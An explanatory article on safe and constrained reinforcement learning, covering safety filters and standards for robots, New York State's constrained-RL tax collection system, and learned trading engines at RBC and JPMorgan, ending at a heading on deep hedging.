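Interventions by the recovery controller also corrupt the training data. If the learning policy proposes a lunge and the recovery controller steadies the robot instead, ordinary training credits the lunge with the steady landing. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrects this by updating the policy only on the actions it carried out itself. Later rewards still count towards those actions, so the policy learns which of its own moves led the recovery controller to intervene.

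With this method, a simulated Unitree Go1 fell 21 times less often during training than with plain PPO and earned at least as much reward. Two simpler simulated robots fell 43 and 255 times less often. Plain PPO had no recovery controller, so the comparison shows the benefit of the whole system more than the benefit of the correction alone. Daneshmand and colleagues assume that a working recovery controller already exists, and they have not tested the method on hardware.

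### What Boston Dynamics has disclosed about Spot

The clearest example already in use is Spot, a four-legged robot that inspects factories and other industrial sites. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains that Spot originally used model-predictive control, which predicts the robot's motion a short time ahead and chooses the best action by solving an optimisation problem. Spot ran dozens of these controllers at once, each with a different plan for its steps, and used the one with the highest score. On average it fell once in hundreds of hours, but running so many controllers took a lot of computing power, and a change that fixed one kind of fall could cause another.

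Boston Dynamics' robot Spot now uses a learned policy alongside its model-based controller, so it no longer has to run many controllers in parallel. The company trained the policy in more than a million simulations, rewarding it for following navigation commands without falling or bumping into things. It then tested the policy on an in-house fleet that runs for over 2,000 hours a week. When engineers could reproduce a robot's fall in simulation, they added it to the training or test scenarios. The policy reached customers in version 4.0 of Spot's software.

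Boston Dynamics reports that Spot is now less likely to fall, even on very slippery surfaces, but gives no new fall rate. It describes reward terms for falls and bumps but no formal constraint in the training. Spot's model-based controller may enforce limits on torque or joint angle, as such controllers can, but the company doesn't say which limits it uses.

*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) went further than Spot's customer software by replacing the walking controller with a fully learned policy, using an interface that gives direct access to the joints. Customers' robots run different software, so the results are weak evidence of how safely those robots walk.

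## What keeps a learning robot from hitting people and objects?

Torque and joint limits mainly protect the robot. A robot that shares a room with people also needs limits on distance and contact, and these are harder to keep because people move.

### Slowing down as the gap closes

A control barrier function is a number, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. Near a person, h can be the distance between the two minus a minimum gap. To leave the robot time to stop, a safety filter limits how fast h may shrink:

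dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a constant the designers choose. The robot must approach more slowly when it has less room.

Suppose the robot is 1.5 metres from a person, the minimum gap is 0.5 metres and α is 1 per second. Then h is 1.0 metre, and the robot may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. If its policy commands 1.5 m/s, the filter cuts that to 1.0 m/s. At a distance of 1 metre, the limit drops to 0.5 m/s. The robot approaches fastest if it always moves at the limit. In that case h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt), so h is 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three, and it never reaches zero.

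Most robots can move in several directions, so the filter computes the command closest to the policy's among those that satisfy the inequality. Moving sideways past the person hardly changes h, so the filter does not change that part of the command.

A larger α lets the robot approach faster but requires harder braking. At the highest allowed speed, the robot has to slow down at a rate of α²h, which is 1 m/s² in the example and 4 m/s² if α is 2. If the motors can't brake that hard, the guarantee fails. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference, extends the theory to robots with limited motor power.

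The inequality also includes the person's own movement. If the person in the example walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s, which an arm bolted to a bench can't do for long. The filter also needs the person's position and speed as inputs.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes the use of control barrier functions on an F-16 test jet. One of its authors runs 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety technology for robots.

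### Learning what each action does

A control barrier function needs equations for how the robot moves. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learned the necessary part from data instead. A small neural network predicts how much each part of an action will change a safety signal, such as a temperature or a position, over the next time step. A safety layer then replaces an unsafe action a with the nearest one that the network predicts to be safe:

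safe action = a − λg, where λ = (predicted signal − limit) / (g₁² + g₂² + …), or zero if that is negative

The numbers g₁, g₂ and so on are the network's estimates of how strongly each part of the action affects the signal. Suppose the tip of an arm is 0.80 metres along a table and must not pass 0.90 metres. One unit of the first motor command moves the tip 0.2 metres, and one unit of the second moves it 0.1 metres. The policy proposes (1, 0), which would put the tip at 1.00 metre. Then λ = 0.10 / 0.05 = 2, and the layer changes the command to (0.6, −0.2), which puts the tip at 0.90 metres.

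Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, in which a ball had to stay inside a box or a spaceship had to avoid walls. The layer prevented every violation in ten training runs per task. When they instead penalized coming close to the edge, violations remained common at all six margins they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the policy with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

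The method has only been proposed, and two of its assumptions would cause problems around people. The formula handles only one active limit at a time, so it could fail when a robot has a person on each side. The network also learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and some of those episodes could end in a safety violation. Dalal and colleagues expect real systems to already have usable logs and a cautious backup controller that takes over before real damage occurs.

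### Offering the policy only safe moves

Both of these filters correct an action that the policy has already chosen. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) instead translate the policy's output so that every action it can choose is safe.

They write each constraint as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state, and add a slack variable μ for the room that is left, so that

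k(s) + μ = 0

The states that satisfy this equation with μ at zero or above form a surface called the constraint manifold. The policy chooses a direction and speed along that surface. Moving towards a limit reduces the slack, μ, and the software slows this reduction as μ approaches zero. Liu and colleagues point out that this is close to a control barrier function, with μ in place of h. In a simulated drone task with disturbances, their method was safer than a barrier-function filter because it adjusted actions gradually on the way to the limit.

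The robot experiment used a KUKA industrial arm that had to shoot an air hockey puck into a goal. Twenty-one constraints kept the joints within range, the mallet at the right height and inside the table's edges, and the elbow and shoulder clear of the table. The policy scored on 87% of shots in simulation but only 12% with the real arm, because small errors in the simulated arm and puck spoiled the aim.

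Liu and colleagues then let the policy keep learning on the real arm for 3,000 shots over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each shot. The success rate rose to 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner, though the planner hit the puck harder. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations was close to zero. The policy was worse after the first 500 shots than at the start, so it helped that the constraints did not depend on its performance.

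These constraints concerned a table and the arm itself, neither of which moves unexpectedly. In a separate simulation, a robot had to get past ten obstacles that moved at up to one and a half times its top speed. It reached its target without a collision in 87% of runs when it knew the obstacles' exact velocities, in 58% when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and in 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary at each moment. Even with exact velocities, the robot could not always escape obstacles that were faster than it was. When the obstacles were no faster than the robot, it still collided in some runs because no available action satisfied all the constraints at once.

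The constraint also has to account for the robot's momentum. In a simulated air hockey test in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a constraint that ignored where the arm's motion would carry it led to about as many violations as no constraint.

### Switching policies at a run

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a faster robot, the four-legged Unitree Go1. An agile policy runs towards a goal while trying to avoid obstacles. A separate network estimates whether that policy will reach the goal without a collision, using the same kind of reachability calculation as the slippery-road system. When the estimate gets too close to failure, a recovery policy takes over. It follows whichever speed and turning command brings the robot closest to its goal, out of those the network rates as safe.

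The team tested the system in simulation with eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres, a harder setting than most of those used in training. Average speeds are for successful runs.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Agile policy with recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
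| PPO-Lagrangian with recovery | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

Recovery cut the agile policy's collisions by about three-quarters and its speed by only 13%. But the share of runs that reached the goal barely changed, because most runs that would have ended in a collision instead timed out with the robot stuck. That is still much better than hitting something.

The real Go1 reached 3.1 m/s. It succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites, and in demonstrations it dodged walking people and a moving pushchair. In a dim corridor, it collided once with an object that its vision network had failed to detect. The risk network learned only from stationary obstacles, and He and colleagues warn that something moving faster than the robot can move under its recovery policy may still hit it. In training, that policy's commands went up to 1.5 m/s forwards or backwards and 0.3 m/s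 sideways, so a jogger could be too fast for it. The robot also looks for obstacles only in a 90° arc ahead.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "find a mug and pick it up", and produces a robot's movements. A safety limit based on distance to the nearest obstacle covers only some of the harm such a robot can do, because the robot has to touch things to do its job, and whether a touch is harmful depends on the object. The project page for *SafeVLA* describes a robot that found the spray bottle it was sent for, kicked a bin, and then knocked over all the fragile items around the bottle.

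Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a VLA as a CMDP with a Lagrange multiplier. The costs cover five kinds of hazard:

- getting stuck or repeatedly colliding in tight corners
- hitting something the robot saw earlier but can no longer see
- damaging fragile objects near the target
- knocking down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

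Each violation adds 1 to the cost. Training used simulated homes drawn from a set of 150,000. The table compares the result with FLaRe, which uses RL for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that penalizes violations. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the average cost per episode.

| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5%, 1.9 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 |
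| Pick up an object | 92.8%, 0.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 |
| Find and fetch | 63.7%, 8.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 |

The constraint reduced total cost across the three tasks by 84%, and the robot succeeded slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties, but none that met the cost limit matched the success rate of the version with a multiplier.

However, a cost of 8.1 per fetch would be a lot in a real home, even if some of it comes from one long scrape that counts at every step. It falls within the limit because Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's final cost. Meeting that limit requires a large improvement over FLaRe, but the limit isn't based on how much breakage a household would accept.

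The paper also reports that the training eliminated runs with a cost above 10. That can't be true in all conditions, because the average cost on fetch tasks rose to 15.3 when the team changed the colours in the scenes. The results were more encouraging when the robots were given instructions they could not carry out. The SafeVLA robot had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the FLaRe robot, mostly because the FLaRe robot kept bumping into things.

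Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy on a real two-armed robot, which picked up objects and avoided obstacles. They published videos but no success or violation rates, so judged by measured results, the method is still at the proposed stage. The five hazards do not include a person.

### What followed in 2026

Newer work suggests that ordinary VLAs need such training. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to two existing simulated benchmarks that recorded only success. The checks detect faults such as using excessive force, tilting a carried object too far, letting it slip, or pushing other objects aside. Fifteen models had success rates above 90% on the tabletop tasks, yet 18–28% of their runs broke at least one safety rule. On the kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one.

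Some of these violations are trivial, since moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres counts as one, so Fan and colleagues also measure how far each run exceeds its limits. They used their safety labels to train one model with DPO, the preference method from the driving section, which reduced its unsafe runs from 15.0% to 9.2%.

Tayal and Nambi (2026) argue in *ShieldVLA* that SafeVLA's limit on average safety cost permits occasional serious violations and can make the robot too cautious even where there is no danger. Their method estimates from the camera image whether the robot can still stay safe. Training optimizes only the task reward when it can, and only the return to safety when it can't. On five navigation and handling benchmarks, this reduced safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points.

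The method still relies partly on averages, because a multiplier tied to the average cost controls how much weight training gives to safety. The safety estimates also come from another AI model, which rates each image on factors such as distance to the nearest obstacle. If that model consistently fails to detect a hazard, such as a glass door, the robot may never learn to avoid it. *SafeDojo* (2026) also takes its costs from predictions, using a model that generates video of what the robot's actions would lead to.

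These methods all act only during training. *VLSA* (2025) instead adds a constraint layer at run time and needs no retraining. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025) apply a reachability check to a robot that takes its commands from a language model. They assume that the obstacles stand still.

### Force, pressure and speed limits near people

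Factories already have rules for robots that work beside people. The main standard is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition incorporates an earlier specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three ways for people and robots to work together under the standard. In hand-guided control, a person steers the robot directly. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as somebody approaches. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can hit or press.

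Speed and separation monitoring has the same purpose as a control barrier function. Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The arm needs half a second to detect them and stop. In that time the person covers 0.8 metres and the arm up to 0.5, so the arm has to start reacting while they are at least 1.3 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor error. The permitted speed therefore depends on the distance and how quickly the arm can stop.

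Where a robot may touch a person, the force limit depends on the part of the body. For sustained pressing, ISO/TS 15066 set limits from 65 newtons on the face to 220 on the thigh. It also limited pressure, because a sharp edge concentrates the force. A push of 140 newtons exerts 70 newtons per square centimetre over 2 square centimetres, but 280 over half a square centimetre. According to InMotion's *Cobot Safety*, a supplier's guide, the 2025 edition kept the force and pressure limits but made testing against them mandatory.

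A force limit also implies a speed limit. If the body gives way like a spring, the peak force of a blow is roughly

F = v × √(m × k)

where v is the speed of impact, m the combined effective mass of the arm and the body part, and k the stiffness. For a chest, take m as 8 kilograms, k as 25,000 newtons per metre, and the limit for a brief blow as 280 newtons, twice the limit for sustained pressing. The arm may then hit at no more than 0.63 m/s. The robot in the first example, approaching at 1.0 m/s, would hit with about 450 newtons if the person stumbled into its path.

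Most of the learned methods above try to prevent contact and are evaluated by how often they fail, while power and force limiting reduces injury when contact happens. Fan and colleagues measure force and set a limit of 200 newtons, which they took from ISO/TS 15066 as a rough substitute. Their simulations contain no people, and 200 newtons would be three times the limit for contact with a face.

### Can a learned policy be the certified safeguard?

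Dalal, Liu, He, Zhang and their colleagues don't present their methods as certified safeguards, and Fan and colleagues say that their safety score does not certify physical safety. A certified product with a learned safeguard may exist elsewhere, but the rules make certification difficult.

One obstacle for learning robots is the reliability that safety standards require. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. Safety functions such as an emergency stop have to meet a performance level, on a scale from a to e. IBF Solutions reports that even robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need level b, which allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. The Go1, a four-legged robot, collided in 5.7% of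 its runs, each of which lasted only seconds. Collisions and dangerous failures are different measures, but the Go1's rate per hour is far higher than the limit for level b.

Another obstacle is that a learned policy can change. IDEC, a maker of safety equipment, explains that only a complete application, including the robot's task program, can qualify as collaborative. InMotion lists program changes among the usual reasons for a new assessment. An arm that keeps learning, as the air hockey arm did, keeps changing its program, so it could need repeated assessments.

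It is more practical to certify a fixed safeguard and let the policy learn within its limits. A conventional safety controller can limit speed and force, or stop the arm when a scanner detects somebody, regardless of what the policy does. A control barrier function or a constraint manifold could in principle do the same, since its equations stay fixed while the policy changes. But the assessment would also have to cover the sensors and software that locate people, since the vision network was the part that failed in the Go1's dim corridor.

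ISO 10218 also excludes many of the places where VLAs might work. Part 1, which covers the robot itself, excludes household products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025). Part 2, which covers the whole installation, excludes places where the public has access (ISO, 2025). A robot that fetches mugs in a home kitchen therefore falls outside both parts.

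## How did New York use constrained learning to collect taxes?

In December 2009 the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance began using a constrained RL system, built with IBM, to decide how to pursue people and businesses with unpaid tax. The system solved a version of the CMDP, and its designers published the constraints, whereas the makers of Waymo's Driver and Spot disclose no formal limit in training. The constraints covered staff time and legal requirements, but none was based on a measure of harm to the debtor.

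### One path for everybody

The department's collections division brings in over $1 billion a year and has more than a million debtors. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012), written by department and IBM staff, describes the old process. The call centre first phoned the debtor. If that failed, the department filed a warrant, a legal claim on the debtor's assets. It then issued a levy, which orders a bank or other third party to hand over the debtor's money, or had money deducted from the debtor's wages.

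Chronic non-payers got a phone call that was unlikely to work. A first-time debtor with a good record could face a warrant when a little more effort to reach them might have been enough. New York assigned cases using crude rules, such as sending every business debt above a certain size to field staff. Some businesses had closed by the time a field agent got to them.

### States, actions and reward

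In the new system, the state was a summary of one taxpayer's case on a given day. It had about 200 features, including the balance owed, tax paid the previous year, payments since the last action, and the number of bank accounts or other sources open to a levy. It also recorded which office held the case and whether the department had already filed a warrant.

The reward was the money collected, and other measures of compliance could be added. A large debt was therefore not always a priority. In *New York state pursues delinquent taxes*, an IBM manager told Government Technology that a business owing $10,000 could be a better target than one owing $100,000, because the larger debtor might have no money left.

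Abe, Melville and colleagues (2010), in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, list the actions with the staff time each one takes and a daily cap:

| Action | Staff time | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Send a letter | 0.01 hours | 5,000 |
| Phone the taxpayer | 0.14 hours | 2,000 |
| File a warrant | 0.01 hours | 5,000 |
| Order a deduction from wages | 0.01 hours | 10 |
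| Serve a levy | 0.09 hours | 5,000 |
| Visit in person | 0.625 hours | 5,000 |
| Move the case to a district office | None | 5,910 |
| Do nothing | None | 100,000 |

The system could also move a case to one of three specialised units. Seizing property, which also requires a warrant, is not among the listed actions, but a department official says in IDC's *New York State Collects Taxes More Effectively and Efficiently* (2011), a report sponsored by IBM, that the system might recommend it. Perhaps field offices decided whether to seize property after the system sent them a case.

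### Staff hours and 300 rules

Each office had a fixed number of staff hours per day. In the paper's example, the call centre had 225 hours, enough for about 1,600 phone calls, 2,500 levies, or a mix of the two.

The department's staff also wrote about 300 business and legal rules that determined which actions were allowed in each case. For example, the rules forbade letters to an invalid address and levies on taxpayers without at least one warrant in force. These were hard constraints. The software removed forbidden actions before it chose, so it could not recommend one however much money it might bring in.

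Staff hours are limited each day and shared by all cases, whereas cost in a textbook CMDP adds up over an episode, which here would be the history of one case. Abe and colleagues therefore limited the total hours used across all cases at each moment, assuming that the mix of cases stays roughly the same over time. An ordinary optimisation program could then enforce the limits in every round of training, with no Lagrange multiplier to adjust.

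### Learning from old cases

The system learned from records of what staff had done and what debtors had then paid. A typical training set had about a million records, covering roughly 200,000 taxpayers at five to ten points in time each.

From these it estimated Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. The basic update is

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × old Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

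where r is the money collected before the next recorded state s′, γ is the discount factor, and α is a step size. In ordinary Q-learning, π(s′) is simply the action with the highest estimated value in s′. In New York's version, π is the policy that collects the most across all cases within the staff limits and rules. The deployed algorithm also compared each action with the best permitted policy and adjusted for the time between actions, which varied from case to case.

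Each round of learning had two stages. First, a regression divided the cases into segments in which actions had similar effects, and estimated the value R(x, a) of each action a in each segment x. A linear program, a standard tool for maximising a total under limits, then chose M(x, a), the number of cases in segment x to receive action a:

maximise the sum of R(x, a) × M(x, a)

subject to the sum of C(x, a) × M(x, a) ≤ B

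C is the staff time per action and B the hours available. Every case also had to receive exactly one action, which could be to do nothing. The next update of the values used the resulting policy, and the process repeated.

One segment contained call-centre cases with no warrant, few recent payments and at least one source of money that could be levied. The program assigned warrants to 5,103 of them and took no action on the other 152. Another segment contained 1,625 debtors who seemed able to pay. The program sent 201 of them to district offices and took no action on the rest, apparently because the offices could not take more cases. Debtors with similar records could therefore be treated differently, much as the delivery robot took the fast route on only one trip in five.

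### What is a warrant worth?

Suppose a warrant brings in nothing by itself, but a levy afterwards brings in $500. The department has 1,000 cases with warrants and enough staff to levy 100 of them. Ordinary Q-learning values each warrant at $500 because it assumes that the best action, a levy, will always follow. The constrained version values a warrant at $50 on average, because only one case in ten will get a levy.

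If a letter takes as much staff time as a warrant and brings in $80, ordinary Q-learning chooses the warrant, while the constrained version chooses the letter. With enough staff for 300 levies, a warrant would be worth $150 and would be the better choice. Real warrants also bring in money directly, so the actual difference is smaller. But the example shows why the staff limits must be applied during learning, because otherwise the system learns to overvalue every action that depends on scarce staff time later.

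Abe and colleagues compared learning with resource limits to applying the limits only when choosing actions, using records from charity mailings and a department store's marketing. They made up the limits for both datasets. Learning with the limits eventually did better on both, and on the charity data the gain was about 4% of what the original policy had earned. They did not publish the same comparison for tax.

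Planning ahead can also matter when staff are not scarce. In *DECODE*, Prado, de Souza and colleagues (2026) simulated consumer debt collection and found that planning six months ahead instead of one raised two systems' scores, measured as a percentage of the best possible result, by 15 to 17 percentage points. But they deliberately chose a setting where planning ahead helps.

### Did the system raise collections?

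Collections rose by $83 million, or 8%, from 2009 to 2010, compared with a usual annual rise of 2 to 4%. The state collected 22% more per warrant and 11% more per levy, while issuing 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies. According to a summary by Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011), also called *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these serious enforcement actions.

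The 22% rise in average revenue per warrant overstates the improvement, because dropping the least productive warrants raises the average even if no extra money comes in. If the missing 9% of warrants would have brought in nothing, dropping them would have raised the average by 10%. But the figures also imply that total revenue rose by about 11% from warrants and about 8% from levies, which better selection of cases could explain.

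Ordinary growth would account for $20 million to $40 million of the $83 million. Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 million to $50 million in its first year, and argue that 2010 should have been a difficult year. Collections had already risen 6% in 2009, helped by a new program that matched bank accounts to debtors and found many new sources to levy. The call centre was also short of staff until October 2010. The division had forecast a rise of only 3%.

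These are good reasons to think that the system helped, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from everything else that changed. Some debtors may have paid in 2010 because their income had recovered after the recession year of 2009, and the recession may have left more unpaid tax to collect. Miller and colleagues answer that collections did not really change in the first year of recovery after the 2001 recession. Resources may also have changed. In Route Fifty's *Tax evaders beware* (2010), the deputy commissioner for tax enforcement said that his operation had grown by about 20% in two years, though this figure may not apply to the collections division.

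A discount on old tax debts is a bigger problem for the comparison, and the papers on the system do not mention it. From 15 January to 15 March 2010, debtors who paid in full got 80% off the penalties and interest on bills more than six years old, and 50% off for bills three to six years old. QNS reported in *State gives break to get PAID* (2010) that nearly 800,000 taxpayers might be eligible. The state's budget office expected $250 million from the program, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Flanagan Making Residents Aware Of State Tax Program* (2010). It is unclear how much came in or whether the $83 million includes any of it, but even a fraction of $250 million could account for the system's apparent gain. The state would also have needed fewer warrants against people who paid to get the discount.

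Before launch, Abe and colleagues estimated the new policy's value by reweighting old cases. If staff had levied 20% of one kind of case and the new policy would levy 40%, each past levy counted double. The estimates clearly favoured the new policy. This method works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the staff's choices and the debtors' payments, but an experienced collector may know things that aren't recorded.

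In *JUBILEE*, Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) simulated debt collection in which hidden facts about borrowers affected both who got a visit and who paid. With these facts hidden, several standard methods agreed closely with one another but scored a policy of field visits about a fifth too low. Estimates from randomised decisions avoided this error, but their margins of uncertainty were about three times as wide.

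A randomised trial would have settled most of this. The department could have left a random share of cases under the old rules and compared the two groups over the same year, when the discount and the recovery would have applied to both. The software could already test two models against each other, but Abe and colleagues report no results from such a test.

### What became of it

The department spent about $4 million on the project, and IBM spent about $5 million on the underlying research. IBM then offered the system to other governments as the Tax Collections Optimizer. Miller and colleagues expected $120 million to $150 million in extra revenue over three years, but the published results cover only the first year.

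Tax Stringer's *Important New York Initiatives to Fight Tax Fraud* (2014) uses the system's name, Case Identification and Selection System, for a program that picks tax returns to audit. It is unclear whether the department still uses the constrained learning engine to collect debts.

### Does debt collection need to be harsh?

Later work has applied RL to other kinds of debt. In *Personalized next-best action recommendation with multi-party interaction learning for automated decision-making*, Cao and Zhu (2021) tested a system at an Australian government agency. For each debtor, the system recommends an action from those that policy permits, using the debtor's whole history of responses instead of a summary of the present state.

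In *Optimal recovery of unsecured debt via interpretable reinforcement learning*, Mark, Chehrazi and colleagues (2022) wanted policies that a human collector could understand and check. Their training penalizes a policy if, all else being equal, it pursues a debtor more aggressively as repayment becomes more likely or less aggressively as the balance grows. They demonstrated the method on a mathematical model of repayment, so it remains a proposal.

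In *When Less Is More?*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied debt collection for very small loans. Collectors usually follow a strict sequence of harsh actions, such as telling a borrower's friends and relatives about the debt. The researchers used RL on past records to look for better sequences. Optimising each instalment separately cut harsh actions by 49%, and optimising over the whole loan cut them by 60%. The whole-loan policy did little at first and became harsher towards the end. It also recovered more money than the usual sequence.

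The study is a good argument against using harsh methods by default, but not against using them at all. The gentler policies worked better for borrowers from good social and economic backgrounds, while the original harsh sequence worked better for the others. A system that maximises recovery would therefore keep using the harsh sequence on the people who are probably least able to cope with the consequences.

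In New York, too, the fall in enforcement was a by-product of maximising revenue. If each warrant or levy affected a different taxpayer, the reported reductions mean that the department filed at most about 390,000 warrants in 2009, or some 1,600 per working day, so the cap of 5,000 a day probably made no difference. If warrants had become more profitable, the same system could have filed more of them. To prevent that, the department could have set a lower cap or added a constraint on harm to debtors, which would have taken one more line in the linear program.

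## What limits govern learned trading and hedging?

New York's tax system chose among about a dozen actions for each debtor. A system that trades shares or options chooses among far more quantities and prices, and may have to act every second. The banks that use such systems mostly limit which actions the policy can choose, while formal limits on losses appear mainly in research.

### Too fast or too slow

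When a pension fund rearranges its investments, it gives a broker a large order, and the broker must decide how fast to fill it. An exchange's order book lists how many shares are on offer at each price. A large purchase uses up the cheapest offers first and leaves only more expensive ones, an effect traders call market impact. In an example from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research arm, 500 shares are on offer at 166.00 and 250 at 166.01. A trader who orders 1,750 shares and will pay up to 166.01 gets only 750 at first, because the next seller wants a higher price.

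A broker can reduce market impact by splitting an order into small pieces, but the price may move in the meantime for unrelated reasons. Suppose that buying 100,000 shares at once costs 8 cents a share more than the starting price. Buying them over a day adds 3 cents a share in market impact, but the price is equally likely to drift 20 cents up or down. The slow order is 5 cents a share cheaper on average, but half the time it costs 23 cents a share more than the starting price. The right speed depends on how much risk the client will accept.

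### RBC's Aiden

RBC's Aiden, which fills such orders for clients, launched in October 2020 with an algorithm for American and Canadian shares, according to RBC Capital Markets' *Award highlights innovative, collaborative approach to deliver a real-world AI solution*. An RBC-sponsored article in The TRADE reports that Aiden has since launched in the UK and Europe.

At each step, Aiden's policy chooses only how aggressive to be, from doing nothing or withdrawing existing orders to buying immediately at the lowest price on offer. Other software turns that choice into an order with a price and a quantity. A bad policy can therefore trade too aggressively or too slowly, but it can't order a million shares instead of a thousand. This protection depends on the software that writes the orders, and RBC Borealis gives no figures for the largest order or the highest price that the software allows.

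The reward compares Aiden's prices with the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of all trades in the period. If 1,000 shares change hands at $10.00 and 3,000 at $10.20, the VWAP is $10.15, and a buyer who paid $10.12 beat it by 3 cents. This benchmark partly hides market impact. If a client's purchases make up a fifth of the day's volume, they also make up a fifth of the average, so pushing the price up makes the benchmark easier to beat. In 2022 RBC added Aiden Arrival, a type of algorithm that traders judge against the price when the order came in. The DESK's *RBC Capital Markets launches Aiden Arrival algorithm* describes it as working within "guardrails".

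RBC trains Aiden with PPO in a simulated market built from historical trading data, sometimes with several policies competing. The policy receives several hundred inputs, including how aggressively it has recently traded and how many shares it still has to buy. Training in simulation keeps an untrained policy from losing a client's money, but it creates a simulation gap because real traders may react to Aiden's orders in ways that past data don't show. The article in The TRADE reports the maker's claim that Aiden keeps up its performance in volatile markets.

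### JPMorgan's order-placement engine

*Idiosyncrasies and challenges of data driven learning in electronic trading* (Bacoyannis, Glukhov and colleagues, 2018) describes the second generation of JPMorgan's RL engine for placing orders. An algorithm that reconsiders its options every second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, compared with about 40 in a game of chess, and each decision can involve several orders at once. The bank's team made the problem manageable by limiting the actions the policy can take and dividing the work into layers. Some policies learn narrow tasks, such as placing an order that waits for a better price or one that trades immediately. Each has its own reward and time horizon. Other policies learn to combine them over longer periods.

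The engine also has to be explainable, and its layers help with that. In some regions, regulators require a bank to be able to explain how its algorithm gets the best possible result for the client. Informa Connect's *The latest in LOXM* (2018) covers a conference where Vacslav Glukhov, one of the engine's designers, discussed LOXM, JPMorgan's RL program for placing orders. He said the bank couldn't simply tell clients and regulators "that's what the machine tells us".

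This requirement can end a project. JPMorgan launched a neural network for currency trades in 2019 but later phased it out, citing its complexity and problems with interpreting data, according to Risk.net's *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*. The bank switched to simpler models that it could explain more easily to clients.

Bacoyannis and colleagues also borrow a distinction from law. Some actions are bad in themselves (*malum in se*) because they lead to bad outcomes. Buying too fast, for example, raises the price and lowers the reward, so the policy learns to slow down. Other actions are bad only because a rule forbids them (*malum prohibitum*), and the policy can't learn the rule from its environment or history. A client may want its purchases and sales to balance so that it isn't exposed to a currency. A trade that upsets the balance can still get an excellent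 price, so a reward based on price would encourage it. New York's tax system avoided this problem by removing forbidden actions from its options before selecting one. Some forms of market manipulation are also profitable, so a trading policy needs imposed rules against them.

The JPMorgan team wrote that client instructions and regulation call for a hierarchy of soft constraints and prohibited actions, and for a robust way to build that hierarchy into training. They did not explain how their engine enforces each level. They trained the engine in simulated markets that reproduced only some properties of real ones. The engine was in use, but outsiders can't check any particular limit from its published description.

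### Putting a price on uncertainty

Ordinary RL maximises the average reward, so in the example above it would always choose the slow order. Bacoyannis and colleagues wanted the policy to take account of bad outcomes as well, and replaced the average with the certainty equivalent. This is the guaranteed result that a client would consider exactly as good as the gamble. The value of an action is

U⁻¹( E[ U( next reward + value of the best action after that ) ] )

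where U is a utility function, which converts money into how much the client values it, and U⁻¹ converts it back. A common choice is U(x) = −e^(−kx), where a larger k means a greater dislike of risk.

The fast order costs 8 cents for certain, so its certainty equivalent is −8 cents for any k. The slow order ends at either +17 or −23 cents. If k is 0.01, its certainty equivalent is −5.0, and the policy trades slowly. If k is 0.05, it is −11.7, and the policy trades fast.

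The method also discounts the distant future without a separate discount factor, because later outcomes are usually more uncertain. At k = 0.05, a drift of 20 cents either way lowers the order's value by 8.7 cents, and a drift of 40 cents either way lowers it by 26.5 cents.

But the certainty equivalent sets no limit on losses. A client who wants at most a 5% chance of losing more than 20 cents can't state that limit as a value of k, so the broker would have to search for a suitable k, as with a penalty coefficient.

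### Deep hedging

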